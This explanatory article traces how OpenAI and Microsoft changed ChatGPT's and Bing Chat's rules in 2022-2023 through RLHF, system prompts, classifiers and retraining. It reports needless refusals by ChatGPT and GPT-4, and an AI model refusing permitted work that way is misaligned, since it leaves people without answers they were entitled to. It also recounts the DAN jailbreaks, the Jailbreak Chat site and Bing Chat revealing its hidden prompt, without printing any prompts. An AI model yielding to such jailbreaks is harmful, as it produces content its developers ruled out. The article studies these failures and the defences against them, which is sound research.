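# How public incidents with ChatGPT and Bing Chat changed their behavioral rules, 2022 to 2023

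## Where a chatbot's rules were kept in late 2022

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT, a conversational program, to the public on 30 November 2022. Microsoft added a similar program, Bing Chat, to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Both ran on OpenAI's large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting one word after another. Users soon published examples of both programs misbehaving, and the two companies repeatedly changed the programs' behavior over the following year.

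A language model's behavior comes from training, so there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to find, as there would be in ordinary software. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI compared the process to training a dog and divided it into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of internet text, and picks up grammar, facts, some ability to reason and many of the biases in that text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to narrow its behavior.

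Developers don't repeat pre-training to answer a complaint. The model series under ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and GPT-4, the model under Bing Chat, finished in August of that year, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Carol Anderson's *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 2*, an explainer written after Bing Chat's troubles, counts the preparation of pre-training data among four points of control, along with fine-tuning, prompt design and content moderation, but changing that data only affects the next model. For a chatbot already in service, a developer can put a rule in the guidelines behind its fine-tuning, in its system prompt, in a classifier, or in limits on the product. A rule such as "Do not complete requests for illegal content", which OpenAI gave in its 2023 post as an example of guidance to its reviewers, works differently in each of these places.

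### Reviewer guidelines

OpenAI pays people to rate a model's answers and write example answers, and gives them written instructions called reviewer guidelines. In 2022 these private guidelines were the closest thing ChatGPT had to a rulebook. In February 2023 OpenAI published an excerpt, which was dated July 2022, as Fortune (2023) reported.

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out those methods in three steps:

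- A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, the pre-trained model they started from, on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
- Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
- The fine-tuned model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

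Using human rankings as a reward in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For ChatGPT, the trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

The last step searches for the model parameters $\phi$ that maximize

$$E_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

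Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer from the model in training. $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives that answer, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, the one that had only seen example answers. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, with $\theta$ standing for the reward model's own parameters. $E$ means an average over prompts and answers. The logarithm grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price, training would push the model toward odd answers that happen to score well. (The version that Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT had one more term, a reward for predicting ordinary pre-training text, which kept older skills from decaying.)

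The reward model learns its scores from the contractors' rankings. If a contractor preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training raises $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02, so the penalty for making an answer a hundred times more likely than it was at the start is 0.09 points. A gap of that size corresponds to only a 52-to-48 preference. Small differences in what contractors prefer can therefore change the model's behavior a lot.

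The formula does not include the text of any rule. A guideline affects the model only by changing which answers contractors write or rank first. Under the rule on illegal content, for example, a contractor who sees two answers to a request for help breaking into a car ranks the refusal above the one with instructions. After many such rankings, the reward model gives similar refusals a high score, and the chatbot produces more of them. OpenAI said that it could not foresee every input, so its guidelines outlined a few categories and left the model to generalize from the rated examples. Whether the model applies the rule to a novelist's question about breaking into a car therefore depends on the examples and on how the model extends them. Even in May 2024, when OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a statement of how its models should behave, it intended the text as guidance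 for researchers and data labelers and was still working on ways for a model to learn from it directly.

Some of a rule's meaning was lost as it passed to contractors and then to reward models. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted the preferences of contractors they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. These figures cover every aspect of quality, not only obedience to rules, but rules reached the model through the same process.

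A rule also had to be in the instructions used for training. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and they left refusals to later work. For the final evaluations, they told contractors that harmlessness outweighs helpfulness for most tasks, and that a harmless answer avoids "promoting illegal activity". In most cases the finished models did what the user asked, even where that could lead to harm.

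Retraining of this kind takes little computing. The reinforcement run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's computing at a quadrillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. The human work is slower, because someone has to notice the problem, amend the guidelines, explain them to reviewers, whom OpenAI met weekly, and gather new examples.

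These models typically fail by learning a lesson too broadly or too narrowly. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed contractors to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT, asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could accurately predict it. ChatGPT was long-winded because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more complete, a preference that need not have come from any guideline. OpenAI warned at launch that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

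### The system prompt

A system prompt is text, hidden from the user, that the developer writes and the product places before the conversation. Microsoft calls it the metaprompt. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each time a user sent a message, the model received that message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results.

A rule in the system prompt reaches the model as text. A developer could add "do not complete requests for illegal content" and see an effect on the next answer, without reviewers or training. Changing the rule took as long as editing and testing a paragraph. Microsoft reported that it was changing Bing daily during the preview, though it did not say how many of those changes were to the metaprompt, Bing's system prompt.

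But a rule in the hidden prompt is only more input, so it works only while it is there. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested an instruction placed before a text, rather than a chatbot's hidden prompt. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared. With an instruction to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. A model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones, and in a chatbot the user's request and the developer's prohibition are in the same input. The user may also get the model to recite the hidden prompt, as happened with Bing Chat in February 2023.

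### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that labels text so that the product can block or redirect a message, regardless of how the chatbot would have handled it. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI used its Moderation API, a service of this type, "to warn or block certain types of unsafe content". When a classifier flagged text in Bing Chat, the system could withhold an answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

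A content filter is built from a list of categories and a large set of labeled texts. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its own. Annotators labeled samples under detailed instructions. The team met regularly to discuss borderline cases and then rewrote the instructions, because vague ones produced inconsistent labels that made the model harder to train. The team also drew new samples from customers' text, because some categories rarely turn up by chance. Self-harm, for example, appeared in 0.04% of sampled prompts.

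This classifier also learns a written rule through human labels, which can go wrong in much the same way. An early version marked the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 constructed examples, some pairing an insult with a demographic group and others pairing the same insult with an object such as a blanket. The score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a standard measure of accuracy for rare categories, where 1 is perfect, but many errors remained. Context is also difficult to judge, because a threat in a short story can read like a real one.

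The moderation service covered the rule on illegal content least well. When Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced the service in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), it covered sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. Some illegal material falls under those headings, such as sexual content involving minors, but a calm explanation of how to shoplift does not. OpenAI added a category for instructions or advice on wrongdoing in September 2024, and *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) gives "how to shoplift" as the example. Adding a category takes longer than changing the score at which a classifier blocks text, which a developer can do in moments, because a new category needs definitions, labels and training.

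### Limits on the product

The bluntest tool restricts how people can use the chatbot without changing the text. Microsoft required users to sign in and admitted them from a waiting list. It also capped the number of turns in a session (a turn is one user message and one reply) after finding that very long chats led to repetitive or off-tone answers. Such a limit is a setting in ordinary software, and a company can change it within hours.

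A limit on turns cannot express a rule about content, since a request for illegal instructions fits into a single turn. Sign-in helps only afterwards, when the company wants to act against an account that has broken its terms. A limit can also rest on a wrong guess about the danger. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. A pilot study then indicated that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

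### Three kinds of fault

A bad answer alone is not enough to identify what went wrong. The developer may have had no rule for the case, or a wrong one. The model may have learned a sound rule badly. Or it may have learned such a rule well enough for ordinary use, and a user found a way around it.

Suppose a chatbot writes a scene in which a burglar accurately explains how to open a certain lock. If the guidelines did not cover fiction, the rule was missing, and someone has to decide what it should be. If they did, and the model still gives the instructions when a user innocently asks for a burglary scene, it learned the rule badly and needs more or better examples. If it refuses both a direct question and an ordinary scene request, and complies only with a prompt designed to get around the rule, the user circumvented the rule. The remedy may be training on hostile prompts or a classifier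 outside the model.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gave four reasons why its models depart from its written rules: training lags behind changes to the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, no training covers every situation, and a model can generalize in unintended ways. In all four cases, the rule is sound but the model has learned it badly. The last two reasons also partly explain why users can defeat a rule, since a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules) often works by creating a situation that the model's training did not cover. The distinction between a badly learned rule and a defeated one is therefore unclear, and much of the later argument about ChatGPT and Bing Chat concerns it. A missing rule is easier to identify for anyone who can read the rules, but in late 2022 the public could not read them.

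### Iterative deployment before and at launch

OpenAI had told the public to expect faults. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, was to release systems in stages and revise them based on what it learned from their use. The March 2022 post on misuse described the practice for GPT-3 and its other models: analyze risks before release, partly by red teaming (having testers try to make the system fail), start with a small group of users, pilot new uses, monitor use through quotas and rate limits, and review incidents.

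OpenAI based its case for the policy on experience. It had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns, but over two years it stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. It admitted that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy. In separate advice to developers, *Best practices for deploying language models*, OpenAI said that in some cases no amount of prevention can rule out unintended harm.

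OpenAI's account of its own record contains few numbers and supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. The company wrote that it had failed to anticipate some of the misuse and had underestimated how much of the rest would occur. Only the misuse it failed to anticipate shows that OpenAI learned something from the release that it could not have written down beforehand.

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI called the release "the latest step" in the same policy. It listed known weaknesses, including that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, promised regular updates, and said it hoped to hear of problems it did not yet know about. Users could report bad answers and content filter mistakes from within the program, and could win up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's services in a feedback contest. OpenAI was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in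 "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", where no one was trying to cause them.

The launch departed from the March description in one respect. GPT-3 and InstructGPT had both begun as private betas, but OpenAI offered ChatGPT for free from the first day, and its post did not mention a waiting list.

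## ChatGPT's launch and the retraining that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022 and expected little of it. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described the preview as an early look at a more polished version of two-year-old technology and a way to find its flaws through public feedback. The magazine's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that OpenAI had presented the program the day before the launch as an incremental update to InstructGPT. Some employees thought that a chatbot built on an old model might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*.

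Because the methods were familiar, the team prepared for this release as it had for earlier ones. Employees and outside groups tried to break the model, and trusted users used it in a private early-access program. They found unwanted outputs, but Agarwal told Heaven that developers could already get all of the same outputs from GPT-3.5, the model series behind ChatGPT.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said the biggest worry was that ChatGPT would make up facts. The team thought ChatGPT could be released if it was more factual and safer than the language models already available, and in the team's "limited evaluations" it was slightly better. OpenAI's launch post illustrated the improvement with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described him as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's answer pointed out that he had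 died in 1506.

Nobody at OpenAI had prepared for so many users. Khaleej Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that after two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day. MIT Technology Review gave a much higher estimate of 100 million users in January. Neither figure was an official count, but even the lower one meant faster growth than Instagram's, which had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million users. ChatGPT often went down because it ran out of processing power.

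With so many users, even rare failures happen often. At 5 million visits a day, a fault that affects one visit in 10,000 occurs 500 times a day, and any user who sees it can post a screenshot.

### What users found

Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with such screenshots in the days after the release. Some of the worst examples the team dealt with were malware for stealing credit card numbers and songs about God's love for rapist priests. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that users had shared outputs they considered politically biased, offensive or otherwise objectionable, and that many of these complaints were valid.

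ChatGPT also made things up. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) found in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* that it almost never expressed uncertainty, even when it was completely wrong. In one test, they asked it to prove a textbook theorem, that the sum of two compact sets is compact. (In ordinary space, a compact set is bounded and includes its own edges.) ChatGPT replied that the theorem was false. Its supposed counterexample was a pair of line segments whose sum is a filled square, which is compact.

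Users also ran into needless refusals. Agarwal said that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from its training on human preferences, and that it refused a lot of requests. In its February post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had wrongly refused some requests and wrongly fulfilled others.

Prejudiced answers proved hard to remove. OpenAI's testers asked GPT-4, the successor model added to ChatGPT in March 2023, for a program that rates people's attractiveness by gender and race. An early version proposed a starting score of 60 for men and 70 for women, with points added or subtracted for race. The released version still offered a program, but warned that the topic was subjective and potentially controversial. OpenAI conceded in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that such warnings may not be enough to discourage unsafe use.

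OpenAI had listed nearly all of these weaknesses in its launch post. Many of the worst examples came from jailbreaks, which the developers had also known about. Agarwal said the team had not "completely missed" them, since users had to try convoluted methods to make them work. The number of users surprised the developers far more than the kinds of failure did. She said ChatGPT's popularity had made known issues critical.

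Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and he thought better decisions in collecting the training data would have lessened the problem. Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for making models do what users want, defended the release by saying that it is very hard to anticipate what the real safety problems will be before people use a system. The interviews only weakly support that claim, because the four developers had expected most of the failures they discussed.

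### From a complaint to a new version

Suppose a user in December 2022 asks ChatGPT for a short biography of a little-known chemist, and the answer credits her with a prize she never won. The user notices and wants to complain.

The user could report the error through the feedback form in the program, and during the first month the report could double as an entry in OpenAI's contest. Under the rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), registered adult users could send in as many reports as they liked until 31 December, and up to twenty of them would each win the $500 prize. Residents of several places, including Brazil, Italy, Vietnam and Quebec, could not take part. Three OpenAI employees were to judge the entries in January on three equally weighted criteria:

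- whether a report helped OpenAI understand harms that could occur in real-world conditions where nobody was trying to cause them;
- whether it was novel, or improved OpenAI's understanding of the system;
- whether it pointed to new ways of gathering feedback from a wider range of people.

When entries tied, the one that scored higher on harms in ordinary use won. The invented prize is such a harm because the user asked an innocent question. It would have scored poorly on novelty because OpenAI had already warned of false answers.

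Someone at OpenAI then has to notice the report. Agarwal said that in the weeks after launch, staff looked at some of the most terrible examples, assessed each one and discussed how to fix it. Leike added that some had gone viral on Twitter, while others came from people who contacted the company quietly. Neither explained how staff sorted the ordinary reports submitted through the form, which must have far outnumbered the notorious ones, so it is unclear whether anyone would have read about the chemist.

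If the report does get through, the question about the chemist can go to reviewers, who write a better answer or rank several of the model's answers. OpenAI had explained at launch why this works badly for made-up facts. Reinforcement learning has no source of truth, and a reviewer who does not check the prize may prefer the answer that mentions it. Example answers can also mislead the model, because a reviewer who looks up the chemist and writes an accurate account may include facts the model does not know. From enough such examples, the model can learn to supply a precise detail whether or not it has the fact.

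Reviewers also bring preferences that nobody has written down. ChatGPT often began its answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which irritated many users. Leike said nobody had explicitly put the phrase in, but reviewers ranked it highly. Agarwal thought the reviewers had started to reward not only the criteria on their list but also what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you are not.

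OpenAI could catch such habits in its weekly meetings with reviewers, where they could raise questions and it could clarify its guidance. In the chemist's case, reviewers might have asked whether an answer that admits ignorance should rank above a fuller one with a doubtful detail. OpenAI has not made public how many changes to the guidelines came out of these meetings. In its February post, it did announce clearer instructions to reviewers about bias and about controversial figures and themes, a change it attributed to the launch.

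The model is then fine-tuned on the new answers and rankings. OpenAI published no details of the training runs behind that winter's updates, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4's training in some detail. To teach GPT-4 when to refuse, OpenAI took most of its prompts from live traffic, with users' consent, and had models and human reviewers sort them into content categories. A conversation could therefore enter the training data without anyone complaining about it. To address false statements, OpenAI reviewed real-world answers flagged as untrue and compiled a set of facts to check models against.

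For refusals, OpenAI also used written rules more directly than human rankings do. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer from the model being trained, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or a reply with disallowed content. The classification became part of the reward. OpenAI had found that human feedback alone left some undesired behavior on prompts for which its instructions to labelers were "underspecified". More rankings under the same instructions would not have helped, because someone first had to decide what the right answer was.

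Finally, OpenAI released a new version. From December, the bottom of the screen showed the version's date, as in "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version". A user could ask about the chemist again and see whether the answer still mentioned the prize, but could not find out whether the complaint had contributed to any change.

The feedback form, the staff's review of notorious examples, the reviewers' ratings and the dated versions are documented for ChatGPT. The use of live traffic and flagged answers is documented only for GPT-4, so their use in the winter updates is an inference. OpenAI did not trace any single complaint from the form to a changed answer. Some data was probably not used until a later model. Agarwal said everything the team was seeing "feeds into a future model", which could mean the next update or GPT-4.

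### The release notes

OpenAI kept a public list of changes, the *ChatGPT release notes*, from the first update onward. The table below gives the four updates it announced that winter, as described in those notes.

| Date | Days since launch or previous update | Changes to the model's answers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | 15 | Less likely to refuse to answer questions | Conversation history; trial of a daily message cap |
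| 9 January 2023 | 25 | Generally better across many topics; improved factuality | A button to stop an answer |
| 30 January 2023 | 21 | Improved factuality and mathematical capabilities | None |
| 13 February 2023 | 14 | None described | Free model adjusted to serve more users; faster version made the default for subscribers; subscriptions sold internationally |

The four updates came over 75 days, about one every 19 days. Another change, on 9 February, let subscribers to the new paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, choose a faster version of the program but did not alter the standard model.

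This quick retraining schedule limits how much the feedback contest could have contributed. Entries were still open on 15 December, and on 9 January the judges were nine days into their month of reading, so the contest's results came too late for the first two updates. Staff may well have read reports as they came in. But OpenAI may not have needed any public reports to make the December change, since it had already identified excessive caution as a weakness when it launched the program.

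The first behavioral change that OpenAI recorded in its release notes made ChatGPT more permissive. It came two weeks after launch, when users were posting examples of harmful output. In its four release notes that winter, OpenAI focused on fewer refusals, better factual accuracy and more capacity, and did not mention jailbreaks. Heaven reported in March that OpenAI's researchers were also working to counter jailbreaks by having one chatbot attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

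Managing capacity took up much of OpenAI's effort. The company presented the 15 December message cap as a way to keep quality high for everyone, and it offered users in the trial more access if they gave feedback. The offer probably brought in more reports, but it also gave users a reason to write something even if they had found no fault.

The claims about accuracy are easier to check, because Frieder and colleagues were already testing ChatGPT when the 30 January version replaced the 9 January one. They collected 709 mathematical prompts, ranging from school algebra to graduate exercises and olympiad problems, and graded the answers by hand from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.20 to 3.29. Individual grades typically differed from the average by more than a point, so a gain of 0.09 is very small. The reply about compact sets came from the newer version, one day after OpenAI announced that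 version's improved mathematical capabilities.

Individual grades changed far more than the average did. About as many answers earned a 4 as before, but fewer than half of them were to prompts that had earned a 4 the first time. Retraining may have improved some skills and damaged others. Chance must also explain some of the changes, since ChatGPT could answer the same question differently on a second attempt, as OpenAI had warned at launch. The test leaned toward difficult mathematics, so it does not rule out a larger improvement in everyday arithmetic. GPT-4 later averaged 4.15 on a representative subset of 170 prompts, a much larger gain than the January update brought.

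The notes are a poorer guide to the model's behavior after 13 February. For the rest of 2023 OpenAI used them to announce new models, plugins, apps and settings, and no entry describes a change in how an existing model answers, though the answers did change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's improved. They found that part of GPT-4's fall came from its being less likely to reason step by step when prompted to, so it had not necessarily lost mathematical knowledge. *ChatLog* (2023), a project that put questions to ChatGPT three times a day from March, recorded answers that became more concise over time.

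Chen and colleagues called the timing and manner of the updates "opaque". A user who gets a worse answer in June than in March cannot tell from OpenAI's notes whether the company changed a rule, made a mistake in retraining or changed nothing.

### Browsing, withdrawn and restored

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced an experimental version of ChatGPT that could read web pages, and began admitting users from a waiting list. Until then ChatGPT had no information about events after September 2021, when its training data ended. OpenAI began offering browsing to all Plus subscribers as a beta feature on 12 May and extended it to the mobile app on 22 June.

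Eleven days later, on 3 July, OpenAI disabled browsing after learning that it could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want". For example, the company wrote, a user who asked for the full text of a web page might get it. OpenAI did not say why it objected to this, but a complete copy lets a reader bypass the publisher's site, along with any advertising or paywall there.

Users could cause this fault without tricking the model, because asking for the text of a page is an ordinary request and a model trained to be helpful will tend to fulfill it. OpenAI clearly had a view of what browsing should not do by the time it wrote the July note. It is not known whether OpenAI had written that down as a rule before the release, so the fault could have come from a missing rule or from one that the model had learned badly.

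During the winter, OpenAI had left ChatGPT running and replaced the model every few weeks. This time, because browsing was a separate feature, OpenAI could switch it off and keep the rest of ChatGPT running while it worked on a fix. Subscribers lost all use of browsing, including harmless uses, for 86 days.

OpenAI began restoring browsing to Plus users on 27 September, again behind a beta setting, and promised current information with direct links to sources. On 17 October it took the feature out of beta for Plus and Enterprise customers. OpenAI did not explain in either note how it had stopped the model from reproducing whole pages, whether by retraining it, changing its hidden instructions or filtering its output.

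## Viral jailbreaks and the cost of stricter refusals

After ChatGPT's launch, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures by AI systems, filed news reports about jailbreaks under the heading "Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease". At first users found jailbreaks on their own, but by February 2023 members of an online forum were improving one together.

That jailbreak was called DAN, after the alter ego it gave ChatGPT. Business Insider traced the idea to a college electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider. Other members of the r/ChatGPT forum developed it. OpenAI already had rules against much of what people wanted from DAN, and ChatGPT usually followed them. For example, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), if a user asked for its opinion of Adolf Hitler, ChatGPT would probably say it had no personal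 opinions or cite its rules on hate speech.

Vice reported that users wrote a new version of DAN each time OpenAI countered the previous one. DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit on 4 February 2023, 66 days after ChatGPT's launch, followed by DAN 6.0 and a variant called SAM. Users chose the version numbers, so they are only a rough record of how OpenAI and users responded to each other. An old prompt might stop working because OpenAI had retrained the model or made an unannounced change to a classifier. A user might also abandon a prompt after one unlucky refusal, since ChatGPT's answers varied between attempts.

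Early in 2023 Alex Albert started a website, Jailbreak Chat, where he collected jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors could submit more, try them and vote on how well they worked. Users could now get around ChatGPT's rules by copying a prompt instead of devising one. Fortune (2023) reported in April that Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. His newsletter on prompts had several thousand followers. Users had also turned to Bing Chat, and in February they got it to reveal its hidden instructions.

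OpenAI could also see the published jailbreaks. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Business Insider that OpenAI was treating the chatbot "as a data operation" and that users were helping to build its guardrails through the examples in their queries.

### Adversarial training

To turn such examples into better refusals, developers use adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that have defeated it. The process has four steps:

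1. The developer collects prompts that made the model break a rule. They can come from public forums, users' conversations, paid testers or another model that generates attacks.
2. Reviewers label the wanted answer, either by writing a refusal or by ranking a refusal above the harmful reply.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples along with its ordinary training data.
4. Testers try the old attacks again, then new ones, and check that the model still answers harmless requests.

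For GPT-4, OpenAI had labelers try to get around the model's intended behavior and trained the model on their rankings of the answers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, this made the model more robust but did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks. OpenAI also had more than 50 outside experts attack the model in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. After one of them got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, OpenAI collected more training data on refusing such requests.

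A model can learn to refuse every collected attack and still comply with the next one. Adversarial training adds the collected attacks to $D$, the set of prompts over which reinforcement learning averages the reward. The model will probably also refuse a new jailbreak that closely resembles one of them. But a jailbreak unlike any of them has had no influence on that average, so the model may treat it as an ordinary request. Because users need only one wording that works, the developer has to anticipate all of them.

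Fine-tuning also leaves in place the harmful knowledge a model acquires in pre-training. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's potential to generate harmful content remained latent after fine-tuning. A developer could instead try to keep abusive material out of the training data. Yacine Jernite, an AI researcher, told Vice that people were working on such approaches but that these approaches were much more onerous and expensive.

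### The price of a stricter threshold

Jailbreaks often resemble requests that a model should answer, so training it to refuse more jailbreaks may also make it refuse more legitimate requests.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and refuses those that reach a threshold. Unlike a classifier, a chat model has no such threshold, but fine-tuning can have a similar effect by making it more or less likely to refuse. The developer compares a threshold of 0.8 with a stricter one of 0.5.

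| Invented example | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Harmful requests answered | 30 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 9,900 | 99 (1%) | 792 (8%) |
| All refusals | 169 | 887 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 59% | 89% |

The stricter threshold stops 25 more harmful answers and causes 693 more needless refusals, about 28 for each harmful answer it stops. Harmless requests are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the subject. Most people would accept 28 needless refusals to stop one usable recipe for nerve gas, but not to stop one insulting limerick.

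The developer in this example could truthfully announce that its chatbot was 83% less likely to answer harmful requests, since the number it answered fell from 30 to 5, without mentioning that needless refusals rose eightfold.

### OpenAI's claims for GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it claimed that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also claimed that GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29% more often. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

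OpenAI noted on its GPT-4 page that the 82% figure came from its internal evaluations. The figure is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 100 of the disallowed requests in a test, GPT-4 would have answered 18. Neither the 82% nor the 29% figure measures needless refusals separately. The 82% figure also covers requests for disallowed content in general, so it does not measure how well GPT-4 withstood new jailbreaks. OpenAI listed adversarial prompts among the limitations it was still working on. It repeated the 82% figure in *Our approach to AI safety*, a post that also defended iterative deployment.

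OpenAI tried to reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. The released version warned about smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free stores. To teach the model such distinctions, OpenAI used its models to rewrite disallowed requests into very similar ones that the rules allowed, then rewarded GPT-4 for answering those. This kind of training helps a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI had already made ChatGPT less likely to refuse in December 2022, according to its release notes.

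OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users part of the credit. Its announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his website, said the company had spent six months aligning GPT-4 "using lessons from our adversarial testing program as well as ChatGPT". It described the results as its best ever, "though far from perfect". ChatGPT had been public for only the last 104 days of that period, a little more than half. OpenAI confirmed that it had trained GPT-4 partly on feedback from ChatGPT's users, but it did not separate their contribution from that of its own testers. The claim that users helped is credible, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much ChatGPT's public release had improved GPT-4.

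### GPT-4 in March and June

OpenAI kept dated copies of its models available to developers, so outsiders could compare versions. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, put them to all four versions, and labeled every reply by hand. They then repeated the test with the top-voted jailbreak on Jailbreak Chat. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered.

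| Model and test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became stricter on both tests. Chen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. GPT-3.5 became slightly more permissive on plain questions, although a difference of six answers in a hundred could be partly due to chance.

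The March version of GPT-3.5 refused plain questions more reliably than any other version tested, but it answered all of them when the jailbreak was used. How reliably a model refuses plain questions is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will resist a jailbreak.

GPT-4's improvement against the jailbreak is harder to interpret. The prompt was public and popular, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on it. If so, the fall from 78% to 31% could reflect a defense against that one prompt, with little protection against new ones. Testing GPT-4 on newly written jailbreaks would have helped settle this.

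The stricter GPT-4 also explained its refusals less. Its average reply to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. In one example, it explained its refusal in a full paragraph in March but gave only a one-line apology in June. It also answered only 22.1% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls in June, down from 97.6% in March. In June it declined, for instance, to predict whether the United States would become less important in the world. The drop may have been over-refusal, or OpenAI may have wanted the model to stop giving opinions.

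Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagreed with some readers who took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they distinguished a model's capability, or what it can do, from its behavior, or what it does in response to a particular prompt. Pre-training gives a model its capabilities, and fine-tuning brings out some and suppresses others. In their view, Chen and colleagues had found changes in behavior but no evidence of lost capability.

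Narayanan and Kapoor objected in particular to the test on prime numbers. In the first version of the study, every number tested was prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would get a perfect score. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", usually without doing the arithmetic.

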